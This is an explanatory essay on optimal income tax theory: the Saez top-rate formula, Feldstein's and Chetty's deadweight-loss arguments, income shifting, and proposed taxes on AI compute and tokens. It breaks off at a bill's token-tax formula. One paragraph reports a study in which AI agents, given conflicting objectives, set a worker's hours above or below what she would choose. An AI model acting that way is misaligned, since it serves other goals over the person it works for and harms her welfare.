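# Does the Saez elasticity of taxable income predict how AI agents would avoid a tax?

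## What does the Saez formula say about how people respond to taxes?

The elasticity of taxable income measures how much the income people report to the tax office falls when the tax rate rises. Economists have estimated it many times for human taxpayers and use it to work out how high a tax should be. Proposals to tax AI systems on their earnings, the computing power they use or tokens (the units of text by which companies bill for language models) raise the question of whether the same measure predicts how AI agents would avoid the tax.

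The measure belongs to optimal tax theory, the branch of public economics that seeks the tax schedule that does the most good once people have reacted to it. An income tax pays for public services and moves money from richer to poorer people, but it also reduces what people gain by earning more. The marginal tax rate is the share of the next dollar of income that goes in tax, so it is the rate that matters when someone decides whether to earn that dollar. The net-of-tax rate is the share the earner keeps, or one minus the marginal rate. The tax base is the quantity the government taxes, which here is reported income.

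### Mirrlees's problem

The modern theory of income taxation starts from the problem that governments can't observe earning ability, which would be attractive to tax because people can't shed it to escape the bill. Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, considered substitutes including intelligence scores, degrees, address and age, and settled on income as the most reliable sign of what a person could earn. But people control how much they earn, and he wrote that full equalisation through the tax system would "completely discourage unpleasant work".

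In his model, a person with skill n who works for time y earns z = n·y. Everyone likes consumption and dislikes work in the same way, so people differ only in n. The government knows how skill is distributed across the population, but it observes only each person's earnings z, not their n or y. It therefore has to tax a highly skilled person who works little the same as a less skilled person who earns the same income by working long hours. The government sets a schedule of how much a person may consume at each level of earnings, and each person then chooses the hours that suit them best. The government wants the schedule that maximizes total welfare without allowing more consumption than the economy produces.

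Mirrlees solved this, but few people could use his solution because it depends on the derivatives of a utility function and on the distribution of skill, neither of which can be measured directly. Applied economists were estimating how earnings respond to tax rates, but they largely worked separately from this theory. *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates* (Saez 2000, final version 2001) connected the two by rewriting the solution in terms of quantities found in tax records.

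### The quantities in the formula

For high earners the rewritten solution needs only an elasticity, a number describing the income distribution and a judgement about whose money matters. The elasticity of taxable income, e, is the percentage change in reported income when the net-of-tax rate changes by one percent. With z for reported income and τ for the marginal tax rate,

e = ((1 − τ)/z) · ∂z/∂(1 − τ).

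Suppose the marginal rate rises from 40 to 41 percent. The earner's share of the next dollar falls from 60 cents to 59, a drop of 1.67 percent, and with an elasticity of 0.25, reported income falls by about 0.42 percent. Because it is based on *reported* income, this elasticity is much broader than the older elasticity of labour supply, which covered only hours of work. Saez, Slemrod and Giertz (2012), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates*, credit the economist Martin Feldstein with using one number to cover every way of lowering taxable income: working fewer hours, choosing an easier career, taking pay in the form of a company car, claiming bigger deductions, and concealing income.

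The Pareto parameter, a, describes how thin the top of the income distribution is. A higher a means fewer very large incomes. High incomes closely follow a Pareto distribution, in which the density of people at income z is proportional to 1/z^(1+a) and the mean income above any high threshold is a/(a − 1) times that threshold. In *The Case for a Progressive Tax*, Diamond and Saez (2011) put the threshold for the top 1 percent of American tax filers at about $400,000 and the mean income above it at about $1.2 million. The mean is three times the threshold, so a is 1.5. They found that a was very stable for thresholds above $300,000. In the 1970s, when American incomes were less concentrated, a was about 2.

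The welfare weight, g, is the value the government places on one more dollar for a top earner, relative to a dollar of public revenue. It is an ethical judgment that data cannot supply, but a common assumption gives a rough value. If the benefit of money rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that doubling consumption is worth the same to everyone, an extra dollar at the 2007 average income of the top 1 percent ($1,364,000) does 3.9 percent as much good as an extra dollar for the median family. This is why Diamond and Saez treat g as close to zero.

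### Deriving the top rate

Take the N taxpayers whose incomes lie above a high threshold z₀, and call their mean income m. The government raises τ, the marginal rate on income above z₀, by a small amount dτ. If nobody changed their behaviour, each taxpayer would pay the extra rate on the part of their income above the threshold, and revenue would rise by

M = N · (m − z₀) · dτ.

Saez calls this the mechanical effect, M. The government values each dollar that top earners lose at g, so their loss lowers welfare by g·M, leaving a net gain of (1 − g)·M.

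But people do change their behaviour. The increase cuts the net-of-tax rate by a proportion dτ/(1 − τ), and by the definition of e mean reported income then falls by e·m·dτ/(1 − τ). The government had been collecting τ on each of those vanished dollars, so it loses

B = N · τ · e · m · dτ/(1 − τ).

As long as (1 − g)·M is larger than B, a higher rate is worth having. Once B is larger, the rate is already too high. The best rate makes the two equal:

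(1 − g) · (m − z₀) = e · m · τ/(1 − τ).

For a Pareto distribution the ratio m/(m − z₀) is exactly a. Dividing both sides by (m − z₀) therefore gives 1 − g = a·e·τ/(1 − τ), and solving for τ gives the top-rate formula:

τ = (1 − g)/(1 − g + a·e).

With g = 0, a = 1.5 and e = 0.25, the result is 1/(1 + 0.375), or about 73 percent. Because g is zero, this is also the rate that raises the most revenue from top earners. A higher rate would be wasteful even for a government that gave no weight to their welfare, because cutting it would both raise revenue and leave them better off.

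Consider a taxpayer with the mean income of $1.2 million, facing the 42.5 percent that Diamond and Saez calculated as the combined American top rate on earnings at the time. One more percentage point costs her $8,000 if she changes nothing. With an elasticity of 0.25, she reports about $5,200 less, and the government loses 42.5 percent of that, roughly $2,200. This loss offsets 27.7 percent of the mechanical gain, so the increase is still well worth making. The loss grows as the rate rises, partly because each dollar she stops reporting would have been taxed more, and partly because one point is a larger share of what she keeps from each extra dollar. At 72.7 percent, if her income is still $1.2 million, one more point reduces her reported income by $11,000, and the lost tax on that is $8,000, which cancels the entire mechanical gain.

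The calculated rate depends mostly on the elasticity. Diamond and Saez note that the 42.5 percent rate would have been best only if e were about 0.9 or, with e at 0.25, if the government valued a top earner's extra dollar at 72 cents. Raising g from zero to 0.04 lowers the calculated rate by only one percentage point. The Pareto parameter matters because a top rate collects revenue only on income above the threshold, while the taxpayer's reaction reduces the whole income. A flat tax from the first dollar applies to the whole income, so a equals 1 and the revenue-maximising rate at the same elasticity is 80 percent.

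The short formula leaves out income effects, the tendency of people whom a tax has made poorer to work more in order to make up the loss. Saez's full version keeps them by using two elasticities. The uncompensated elasticity, eᵘ, is the whole response to a tax change; the compensated elasticity, eᶜ, is the response that would remain if the taxpayer got back enough money to be as well off as before. The top rate becomes

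τ = (1 − g)/(1 − g + eᵘ + eᶜ·(a − 1)),

which collapses to the short formula when the two elasticities are equal. For a given eᶜ, stronger income effects mean a lower eᵘ and so a higher best rate. Saez and colleagues leave income effects out of most of their analysis because there is little evidence that they are large for reported income.

### Rates below the top

The same reasoning works at any income. Let the government raise the marginal rate only within a narrow band around income z. People inside the band have a reason to earn less there. Everyone above the band pays more tax on income they have already passed through, while their own marginal rate stays where it was. Balancing the loss inside the band against the gain from everyone above it gives, in the version without income effects that Diamond and Saez use,

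T′(z) = (1 − G(z))/(1 − G(z) + α(z)·e(z)).

Here T′(z) is the marginal rate at income z, e(z) is the elasticity of people at that income, and G(z) is the average welfare weight of everyone who earns more than z. The term α(z) equals z·h(z)/(1 − H(z)), where h(z) is the density of taxpayers at z and H(z) is the fraction who earn less. It compares the income at stake inside the band with the number of people above it. Under the formula, marginal rates should be high where few people have incomes in the band and many earn more, where those in the band react little, and where the government puts a low value on extra money for those above it.

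In the Pareto tail, α(z) is constant and equal to a, so the general formula reduces to the top-rate formula. At lower incomes α(z) varies. In American data for 2005, it peaked at 2.17 at an income of $135,000 and settled near 1.5 above $400,000. For an income of $100,000, with an elasticity of 0.25 and G(z) at 0.5, Diamond and Saez calculate a marginal rate of 49 percent, compared with 73 percent for the top 1 percent. These numbers imply that marginal rates should rise with income through the upper part of the distribution.

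Nobody earns more than the highest earner, so at that income a goes to infinity and the best marginal rate on the last dollar is zero. Theorists long took this for the main lesson of the model, but Diamond and Saez dismiss it as irrelevant to policy. The data support them. Even among the 400 highest-income American taxpayers in 2007, whose incomes began at $138.8 million, a was 1.67. The zero rate applies only to the top earner. If the runner-up earns half as much, a is already back at 2 just above the runner-up's income. The problem is negligible in a population of millions, but a population of four or ten can't be assumed to have a smooth tail.

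### Why one number can stand for everything

The formula treats a surgeon who operates less the same as a surgeon who hires a better accountant. The justification is a result from calculus called the envelope theorem. People who have already arranged their affairs as well as they can are indifferent to a small change. They would already have worked longer if that made them better off, or stopped sooner if the last hour made them worse off. So when a small tax rise leads them to drop that hour, dropping it leaves them almost no worse off. They lose only the extra tax on the income they still report.

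Saez and colleagues put it formally. Let V be the highest welfare that the taxpayer can reach by choosing reported income z, and let u_c be the value to them of one more dollar of consumption. A small rise in the top rate changes V by

dV = −u_c · (z − z₀) · dτ.

The change in z appears nowhere in this expression. In dollars, the taxpayer's loss equals the mechanical tax increase, person by person.

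The approximation works well for small changes. The taxpayer in the earlier example faces $8,000 of extra tax from a one-point rise and responds by reporting $5,200 less. That response, whatever form it takes, leaves her only about $26 better off than if she had done nothing. For a ten-point rise, the mechanical tax increase is ten times as large, at $80,000, but the benefit of adjusting is about a hundred times as large, at about $2,700. "To first order" means that the approximation neglects this benefit, which grows with the square of the change.

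The same reasoning applies to avoidance. At a marginal rate of 42.5 percent, a taxpayer gains by accepting up to 42.5 cents' worth of fees, inconvenience or unwanted fringe benefits to keep a dollar out of the tax base. A careful taxpayer therefore gives up about 42.5 cents to shelter the last dollar and ends up no better off, while the treasury loses 42.5 cents. The same holds for the last hour of work forgone. In both cases society's loss equals the lost revenue, so measuring the lost revenue is enough. At an elasticity of 0.25 and the 42.5 percent rate, Saez and colleagues calculate that each extra dollar raised from the top bracket costs its taxpayers $1.38, of which 38 cents is waste.

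Saez's derivation uses only an average of individual elasticities, weighted by income, so some taxpayers may respond strongly to a tax and others not at all. This is an advance on Mirrlees's model, in which people share the same tastes.

### What the argument assumes

The claim that a marginal adjustment does not hurt taxpayers assumes that they choose what is best for themselves. Mirrlees made this assumption but doubted it, because he thought people with high incomes often work for reasons that have little to do with pay. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, examine a clearer failure of the assumption, in which an AI agent chooses a worker's hours by a rule that the government cannot see. A tax that reduces her hours directly benefits her if the agent has her working more than she would choose, because her last hour leaves her worse off, but it directly harms her if the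 agent has her working less. They construct economies with identical incomes and tax responses in which the same reform has different effects on welfare. They also ran five AI models 4,500 times on a choice of working hours. When told to serve the worker faithfully, the models always picked the option with the best score, but under conflicting objectives some raised hours, some lowered them and one mostly left them unchanged.

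Because of this failure, we can no longer infer that a dollar of lost revenue measures a dollar of harm, but the rest of the formula is unaffected. The mechanical gain and the behavioural loss are both sums of revenue, and they stay the same whatever led the taxpayer to report less. The formula therefore still holds when g = 0, where the aim is to collect as much revenue as possible from top earners.

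The derivation also assumes that taxpayers do not affect one another. Mirrlees supposed that a person can vary how much they work without changing the price of their labour. But a lower tax on surgeons may increase the supply of surgery and reduce what surgeons earn, so that part of the benefit goes to other people. Similarly, when pay is set by bargaining, one person's gain may be a colleague's loss. A charitable donation reduces the donor's taxable income but helps somebody else, so the lost revenue overstates the harm.

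Mirrlees's model also leaves out time. He calls its economy "timeless", and it has no saving and no future years. Real taxpayers pay tax repeatedly and have some control over which year their income arrives in, so, as Diamond and Saez point out, the relevant quantity is the present value of all the tax they will ever pay. Moving a bonus from January to the previous December, for example, lowers one year's tax base and raises another's. A high top rate might also discourage someone from training as a surgeon, but a single-period model can't include slow responses like this.

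Finally, the change has to be small. The e and a in the formula are the values that would hold at the best rate, but economists measure them around the taxes that people currently pay. Going from 42.5 to 73 percent is a very large step, and Saez and colleagues warn that an elasticity estimated near the existing system may not carry over to a hypothetical one. They cite work by Raj Chetty and others on Danish tax records, in which large jumps in the marginal rate gave higher implied elasticities than small ones, probably because a small tax change isn't worth the trouble of changing jobs or hours. The 73 percent figure is better read as a rough guide to the direction and size of the change than as a target.

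### Estimates for people

In a 2012 review, Saez and colleagues put the best available estimates of e between 0.12 and 0.40, so the 0.25 used in the worked example is near the middle. With a at 1.5 and g at zero, an e of 0.12 gives a top rate of 85 percent, and an e of 0.40 gives 62.5 percent. Early studies of the American tax cuts of the 1980s had produced much higher estimates, which suggested that the government could gain revenue by cutting rates. Better data and methods led to lower estimates. Saez and colleagues said they knew of no convincing estimate of the long-run elasticity, since the usual methods capture what happens within a few years of a reform.

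Neisser (2021) gathered the largest collection of estimates, 1,720 from 61 studies, in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income*. The mean was 0.287 for income before deductions and 0.403 for income after deductions, a gap one would expect if claiming deductions is among the easier ways to respond. These means are less reliable than they look, because once Neisser accounted for the methods of the original studies, the averages ranged from 0.053 to 0.120 before deductions and from 0.074 to 0.827 after. She also found signs of selective reporting, with an unusually large number of results that were statistically significant or in line with earlier findings. For income before deductions, this bias raises the estimates, so the lower figures are more believable.

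Recent studies agree that people with high incomes respond more to taxes, but disagree about why. Graber, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026), in *Substitution and Income Effects of Labor Income Taxation*, used a Norwegian reform that cut marginal rates on middle and high incomes. They estimate a compensated elasticity of 0.1 in the middle of the distribution, rising to about 0.45 at high incomes, and conclude that lower top rates would bring in more revenue. Diamond and Saez recommended higher top rates for the United States. Both can be right, because the best top rate for any given elasticity is lower where the top tail of the income distribution is thinner, and Saez observed that most European countries have thinner top tails than the United States. Dufour, Michaud and Smart (2026), in *Salience and the Elasticity of Taxable Income*, also find stronger responses at higher incomes. They argue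 that the very rich notice a change in the top rate because it alters their total tax bill far more than that of someone just inside the bracket, and that the underlying willingness to trade income for other things is much the same across taxpayers.

Elasticities also depend on people's opportunities to avoid tax. In the Danish records that Saez and colleagues discuss, elasticities are larger for the self-employed than for employees, and larger for capital income than for labour income. De Rosa, Leites and Rueda estimate an elasticity of 0.77 within the top 1 percent of labour incomes after a 2012 reform in Uruguay, where some taxpayers moved entirely from the personal income tax to the corporate one. Companies respond even more strongly in some countries. *The Elasticity of Corporate Taxable Income Across Countries* (2026) reports an average of 0.79 over sixteen countries, with a range from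 0.08 to 1.9. Because an elasticity reflects opportunities to avoid tax as much as people's taste for work, later versions of the theory use separate elasticities for work and for income shifting.

### Gaming, evasion and learning agents

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) defines tax gaming as strategically earning different incomes at different times, and tax evasion as failing to report income. Under a tax of 10 percent on the first $50,000 earned in a year and 40 percent on anything above, a builder who sells two houses in one year, earning $50,000 from each, owes $25,000. If she delays the second sale until January, she earns $50,000 in each year and owes $10,000 in total. She has gamed the tax, saving $15,000 while building the same houses and reporting all her income. If she had sold both houses in the first year and reported the income from only one, that would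 have been evasion. Gaming does not change her total income over the two years, so an elasticity computed on that total would be zero even though the government loses more than half its revenue.

Zheng and colleagues tested Saez's formula in simulations where the taxpayers are learning agents, programs that improve by trial and error through reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent receives some information about its surroundings and picks an action, such as gathering wood, trading or building a house. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each available action, encoded here in a neural network. After each action the agent receives a number, called the reward, and over many repetitions training adjusts the policy so that actions leading to more reward become more likely.

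Zheng and colleagues set the reward equal to the change in the agent's utility from one step to the next. Utility rises with the agent's after-tax money, at a diminishing rate, and falls with the labour it has done. The agents therefore stand in for Mirrlees's workers, who like consumption and dislike effort. They learn how to respond to a tax through training, not from programmed rules. A new tax rate changes the reward that follows from each action, and further training shifts the policy towards the actions that now bring the most reward. The simulated government sees all income, so agents cannot evade the tax, but they can choose when they earn.

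## How does the theory handle activity that moves to untaxed channels?

When a taxpayer reports $1,000 less after a tax rise, her tax return doesn't show whether she earned less or took the money in a form the tax doesn't reach. Feldstein (1995), in *Tax Avoidance and the Deadweight Loss of the Income Tax*, argued that economists don't need to know which. Later work kept much of his argument but made three corrections, which matter most for taxpayers who can move income easily.

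### Why Feldstein counted every response alike

At a marginal tax rate of 40 percent, an employee can cut a dollar from her taxable income by working less, taking untaxed benefits in place of pay, or spending the dollar on something deductible. Each option costs her 60 cents of ordinary spending. If the rate rises to 50 percent, each costs her 50 cents. Because the prices of leisure, untaxed benefits and deductible spending always change together, economists can treat them as one good, known as a Hicksian composite. The elasticity of taxable income measures how strongly people switch to this good when it gets cheaper. That is enough to calculate the deadweight loss, the harm that a tax does beyond the money it collects.

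In the journal version of his paper, Feldstein (1999) estimated the deadweight loss of the American income tax at up to 30 percent of its revenue, more than ten times Arnold Harberger's 1964 estimate. He thought the loss from raising existing rates might exceed $2 for each extra dollar collected. In the 1995 version, he had also calculated that repealing the 1993 tax rise on high incomes would cut the deadweight loss by $24 billion and increase revenue.

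Saez and colleagues estimated that raising an extra dollar of tax from the top bracket causes an efficiency loss of 38 cents, at an elasticity of 0.25. At an elasticity of 0.6, the same calculation gives about $2. Much of the difference between such estimates can therefore come from the elasticity alone, so it matters a good deal which responses the elasticity includes.

In *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity*, Kopczuk (2025) explains where the argument fails. Like the derivation of the top-rate formula, the argument requires taxpayers to make small adjustments that affect nobody else, so it does not cover all-or-nothing decisions such as turning a business into a company. It also requires that income leaving the tax base not reappear in another taxed form or another year, because the government would then recover some of the revenue. An untaxed company car meets these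 conditions reasonably well, but a fine for evasion or a bonus that an executive brings forward to December does not.

### When the cost of sheltering is somebody else's gain

A taxpayer facing a 40 percent rate will pay up to 40 cents to hide a dollar. Feldstein counts those 40 cents as waste, which is right if they pay for an accountant who could have been doing something useful. But if the cost is the risk of a fine, on average she pays the 40 cents to the government. She and the government are then as well off as if she had declared the dollar, and the economy produces as much as before.

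Chetty (2008), in *Is the Taxable Income Elasticity Sufficient to Calculate Deadweight Loss?*, built this distinction into the theory. Let a taxpayer earn y, shelter x and report z = y − x. Welfare W is the taxpayer's own welfare plus tax revenue and any fines. If sheltering uses up real resources and nothing else, a small rise in the tax rate τ changes welfare by

dW/dτ = τ · ∂z/∂τ,

which is Feldstein's result, because only the response of reported income appears in it. If the whole cost of sheltering is a transfer to somebody else, the change is

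dW/dτ = τ · ∂y/∂τ.

Now only the response of earned income matters. A tax that leads people to hide income but not to earn less of it has no deadweight loss at all. In the general case, with μ for the share of the sheltering cost that uses up resources,

dW/dτ = τ · [μ · ∂z/∂τ + (1 − μ) · ∂y/∂τ].

Take the taxpayer from the earlier example, who reported about $5,200 less when her 42.5 percent rate rose by one point. Suppose she earns $1,200 less and shelters the other $4,000. If the cost of sheltering consists entirely of resources, the waste is 42.5 percent of the full $5,200, or $2,210. If resources make up only a tenth of that cost, the waste is $510 from the lost work plus $170 from the sheltering, or $680.

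Fines are the simplest transfer, but Chetty gives others. An executive who takes part of his pay as a better office shares some of the benefit with colleagues and leaves the office to his successor when he changes jobs. A firm caught evading tax may lose clients to a competitor. But someone who dislikes risk suffers from the uncertainty of an audit even if she is never caught, and that loss is not a transfer because nobody else gains from it. A transfer also doesn't deter anyone if the parties can bargain over it, for instance if the executive's colleagues accept lower pay in return for the better office.

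Chetty made rough estimates of μ from market prices. A business that hides income by dealing in cash gives up the convenience of card payments, for which firms are willing to pay fees of 2 to 4 percent. Seven offshore banks charged on average 0.2 percent of the balance to set up and maintain a $1 million account, and six law firms charged about 2 percent to set up a trust of the same size. With a top tax rate of about 40 percent, these costs would put μ at a tenth or less. However, the formula needs the cost of sheltering the last dollar, which could be higher than these average costs. Some forms of avoidance are also as wasteful as Feldstein supposed. People who buy a bigger house or fly first class only because the tax system favours it will do so until the last dollar they spend is worth just 60 cents to them.

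If hiding a dollar costs 2 cents and saves 40 cents in tax, the theory has to explain why anyone who can hide income declares any. Fines and other transfers are one explanation. Chetty (2009), the journal version, adds that some people overestimate the cost of sheltering. In both cases, the resources used to shelter the last dollar are worth less than the tax saved, so the elasticity of taxable income overstates the harm.

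The elasticity still matters for setting the rate. Chetty shows that even when sheltering wastes no resources, the best rate depends on how both reported and earned income respond to the tax, because the response of reported income determines how far the government must raise the rate to collect another dollar. If the government gives no weight to top earners' welfare, the correction matters only when the transfer returns to the government as fines or other taxes.

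### An elasticity that the government can change

The top-rate formula treats e as a property of taxpayers that the government cannot change. That is plausible for people's willingness to work, but much less so for avoidance, which depends on what the law exempts and how well the tax office enforces it. Kopczuk and Joel Slemrod developed this point in a 2002 paper, *The Optimal Elasticity of Taxable Income*, in which the government chooses the breadth of the tax base as well as the rate.

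A simple version of their model has no labour supply decision. People divide their spending between goods in fixed proportions, and the government taxes their income but lets them deduct spending on some of the goods. The compensated elasticity of taxable income then equals the share of the budget spent on deductible goods. If that share is 30 percent, the elasticity is 0.3. If the government ends most of the deductions and brings the share down to 10 percent, the elasticity falls to 0.1, though nobody's tastes have changed. In the top-rate formula, with a at 1.5, this fall raises the optimal rate from 69 to 87 percent.

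A broader tax base costs more to administer, so the government in the model broadens it until extending it further is not worth the expense. The best elasticity is therefore usually above zero. It is lower for a government that cares more about redistribution, because that government wants higher rates and loses more when people avoid them.

Even an accurate estimate of e can therefore mislead if it is put straight into the formula. Kopczuk points out that an estimate made under a narrow base may imply that the tax system should be less progressive, when a more progressive system would be best if a reform also broadened the base.

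The evidence supports the direction of the effect more than its size. Kopczuk (2003), in *Tax Bases, Tax Rates and the Elasticity of Reported Income*, found that Americans' response to the tax reforms of the 1980s depended on the deductions available to them. This helps explain why earlier studies disagreed so widely, since they measured responses under different rules. He estimated that the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which lowered rates and removed many deductions, cut the cost of collecting another dollar of revenue by 2 cents, and that about half of that reduction came from the broader base. That one cent is small compared with Saez and colleagues' 38 cents. Kopczuk's 2025 note also cites direct evidence from the Democratic Republic of Congo that enforcement affects how property owners respond to tax rates.

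### Separating work, shifting and bargaining

If the government can change one part of the elasticity but not another, it needs to know how big each part is. In *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes*, Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva (2011) split top earners' response to taxes into three elasticities. The real elasticity, e₁, covers changes in work and production. The avoidance elasticity, e₂, covers income that taxpayers still receive, but in a form or at a time that is taxed less. The bargaining elasticity, e₃, covers effort people put into getting a larger share of what others produce.

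Leave bargaining aside for the moment. Taxpayers pay the top rate τ on reported income and a lower rate t on income they have shifted. Moving another dollar saves τ − t, and they go on moving income until the last dollar costs that much in fees and inconvenience. The derivation then differs from that of the basic formula in a single term. When the government raises τ slightly, reported income falls, and the government loses τ on each dollar that leaves the base. But it collects t on the dollars that have only moved. The best rate balances the mechanical gain against this smaller loss:

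(m − z₀) = m · (τ·e − t·e₂)/(1 − τ).

Here m is again the mean income of top earners, z₀ the threshold and e the total elasticity of reported income. Dividing by (m − z₀), replacing m/(m − z₀) with the Pareto parameter a and solving for τ gives

τ = (1 + t·a·e₂)/(1 + a·e).

If nobody is sheltering income to begin with, e is simply e₁ + e₂, and the formula becomes

τ = (1 + t·a·e₂)/(1 + a·(e₁ + e₂)).

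Otherwise e₁ must be multiplied by the ratio of real to reported income, which makes little difference unless people shelter a large share of their income. All these formulas assume g = 0.

Let a be 1.5, e₁ be 0.2 and e₂ be 0.5. Of every $7 that leaves the tax base, $2 is income that people no longer earn and $5 is income they have moved. If the government does not tax shifted income, the best rate is 1/2.05, or about 49 percent. If it taxes shifted income at 20 percent, it recovers $1 of tax on those $5, and the best rate rises to 1.15/2.05, or about 56 percent. If it taxes shifted income at the same rate as other income, moving it saves no tax, so people stop. The avoidance elasticity e₂ then drops out of the formula, and the best rate is 1/(1 + a·e₁), or about 77 percent.

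Feldstein was right about the first case, where shifted income escapes tax entirely. Only the total elasticity of 0.7 matters there, and the best rate is 49 percent even if the whole response comes from people working less. In the other cases, the best rate depends heavily on how much of the total comes from people working less (e₁) and how much from avoidance. If there were no avoidance, taxing the alternatives would achieve nothing and the best rate would stay at 49 percent. An economist who knew only the total couldn't tell whether the best rate was 49 or 77 percent.

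The 77 percent rate also requires that the government can set t freely. Piketty and colleagues accept that it often can't. Avoidance through fringe benefits exists only because the law created the opportunity, so the government can end it by changing the law, though interest groups may fight the change. Cash businesses and offshore accounts are harder to tax because the government has to find the income first. Piketty and colleagues think avoidance at the top could be very small in a modern economy with good records and international cooperation, but not in a poor country where most businesses are small and informal.

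A larger bargaining elasticity, e₃, has the opposite effect and raises the best top rate. An executive who keeps little of each extra dollar has less reason to fight for a raise, and if the raise would have come out of other people's pay, those people keep the money. The calculation is the same as for shifted income taxed at 100 percent, because every dollar the executive fails to win goes to someone else.

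To estimate the three parts, Piketty and colleagues compared 18 rich countries from the 1970s onwards. The top 1 percent's share of income rose more in countries that cut their top tax rates more, which implied a total elasticity of about 0.5. If the tax cuts had led top earners to produce more, those countries should also have grown faster, but they did not. The preferred split was at most 0.2 for e₁, zero for e₂ and at least 0.3 for e₃, which gives a best top tax rate of 83 percent. The best rate would be 57 percent if e₁ made up the whole 0.5. Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva (2014), the journal version, adds that American chief executives are more often paid for good luck when top tax rates are low.

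The case for bargaining is weaker than the case for separating the elasticities. Governments that cut top rates in the 1980s also changed their labour and financial markets, so a comparison of 18 countries can't easily separate the effects of the tax cuts from those of the other changes. The 2011 version calls the exercise an illustrative first step. The formula for real and shifted income does not depend on that exercise.

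### What American and Russian taxpayers did

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 is the best-known case of income moving between tax bases. It brought the top rate on personal income below the rate on corporate profits. Most companies could choose to have their profits taxed as their owners' personal income, and a great many did. If a company with profits of $500,000 switched, its owners' personal returns showed $500,000 more income and corporate returns showed $500,000 less, though the business had not changed.

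Personal tax returns showed top incomes jumping just after a cut in the top personal rate, as a large elasticity predicts. Feldstein had estimated the elasticity from this reform. Slemrod argued in 1998 that some of the increase was income shifted from the corporate tax base, and that economists should study the two bases together and over time. Kopczuk thinks the neglect of other tax bases is still the biggest weakness of the empirical work. He would go further than Slemrod and measure how total revenue responds, since it makes little sense to add income taxed at 20 percent to income taxed at 40 percent. This is hard because tax offices rarely link a person's records with those of the businesses they own.

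Switching between tax bases also doesn't fit the assumption that small tax changes cause small responses. A small change in the gap between two tax rates can lead a company to move all of its profits from one base to the other. The Uruguayans who left the personal income tax for the corporate one also switched completely, but in the other direction.

People also move income between years. American executives exercised far more stock options in 1992, before the top rate rose in 1993, and investors sold assets in 1986 to avoid a coming increase in the capital gains tax. Such shifts can distort the results of a study that compares the year before a tax change with the year after. Suppose an executive who earns $1 million a year takes $100,000 of the second year's pay in the first. He reports $1.1 million before the change and $900,000 after it, a fall of 18 percent. If the tax increase cut his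 net-of-tax rate by 10 percent, the comparison gives an elasticity of about 1.8, even though his total income over the two years is the same as it would have been without the change.

Chetty describes work by Yuriy Gorodnichenko and others on Russia's 2001 flat-tax reform, after which the income people reported changed a great deal. If people had started working much more, or had previously spent heavily to hide their earnings, their consumption should have changed too. Neither its level nor its composition changed much, so most of the response was in reporting, and hiding income had used few real resources.

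Shifting does not explain all changes in top incomes. Piketty and colleagues tested whether the long rise in the American top 1 percent's share was merely income that had previously been hidden in lightly taxed forms. If it were, a broad measure that includes capital gains should have grown much less than the narrower measure of ordinary taxable income. The two measures grew by almost the same amount, so Piketty and colleagues concluded that e₂ was below 0.1 over the long run. In their reading of the wider literature, every convincing large elasticity came from avoidance or short-run changes in timing, and no study had convincingly shown that high earners' real activity responds strongly to tax rates in the short or medium run.

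### What happens when shifting gets cheaper

Suppose a taxpayer finds a cheaper way to move income. Her willingness to work hasn't changed, so e₁ stays the same. But she now moves more income for any given gap between τ and t, and usually responds more strongly when the gap widens. The avoidance elasticity rises, and the reported base becomes more sensitive to the tax rate, even though she produces as much as before at each rate.

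The effect on the best tax rate depends on what the government does with the income that moves. With a at 1.5 and e₁ at 0.2, and leaving out the small adjustment for income already sheltered, the formula gives these rates:

| Avoidance elasticity, e₂ | Shifted income untaxed | Shifted income taxed at 20% | Shifted income taxed like the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 56% | 77% |
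| 1 | 36% | 46% | 77% |
| 2 | 23% | 37% | 77% |
| 5 | 11% | 28% | 77% |

As e₂ grows, the best rate falls towards t, the tax rate on the alternative. When e₂ is large, a government that leaves the alternative untaxed can't collect much from the original base at any rate, and one that taxes the alternative at 20 percent can't usefully charge much more than 20 percent on the original base.

The alternative is often a real source of income that the government has its own reasons to tax differently. Piketty and colleagues study this case using labour and capital income. Suppose the real elasticity is 0.2 for labour and 0.5 for capital, top earners receive equal amounts of each, and a for labour income is 1.5. If they can't shift income between the two, the revenue-maximising rates are 77 percent on labour and 67 percent on capital. If they can shift it almost freely, they respond to any difference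 in rates by moving income to the kind taxed less, so the best policy is a single, still high rate of about 70 percent on both.

In that situation, separate estimates for labour and capital would both show very large elasticities, even if neither kind of activity responded to taxes at all. If both rates rose together, the gap between them would stay the same, so nobody would have a new reason to shift income between them, and any remaining response would be a real change in activity.

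The theory therefore predicts that a taxpayer who can shift income very easily will respond strongly to a tax on one channel and much less to an equal tax on every channel. If shifting becomes easy enough for her to move all her income, how much she works depends on the tax rate where that income ends up and no longer on the rate on the original base.

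## What would a tax on AI earnings, tokens or compute fall on, and who would respond?

How easily AI activity can avoid a tax depends on what the tax measures. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) groups the options into taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and products, and automation, plus general taxes on business and wealth. Most are still proposals, and nearly all would tax a company on something it buys, uses or sells.

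### Laws and bills in late 2026

Virginia already has such a tax. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data-centre operators 1.1 cents for every kilowatt-hour they consume between July 2026 and July 2028. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes it as apparently the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. A summary by the law firm Williams Mullen, *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026), says the tax also covers some of the power that operators generate themselves, and that the state will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year. At 1.1 cents, the state reaches that cap when its data centres draw about 6.2 gigawatts on average, and growth beyond that brings in no more revenue.

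In Congress, the bill closest to a token tax is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), or H.R. 10044, which Representative Greg Casar introduced on August 6 and which is now before two House committees. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reported in September that large AI companies would owe either 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their revenue from AI services, whichever is more. Those rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, and they rise with it. With T for the value of the tokens and R for the revenue, including some transactions with affiliated companies, the starting tax is

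tax = max(0.02·T, 0.03·R).

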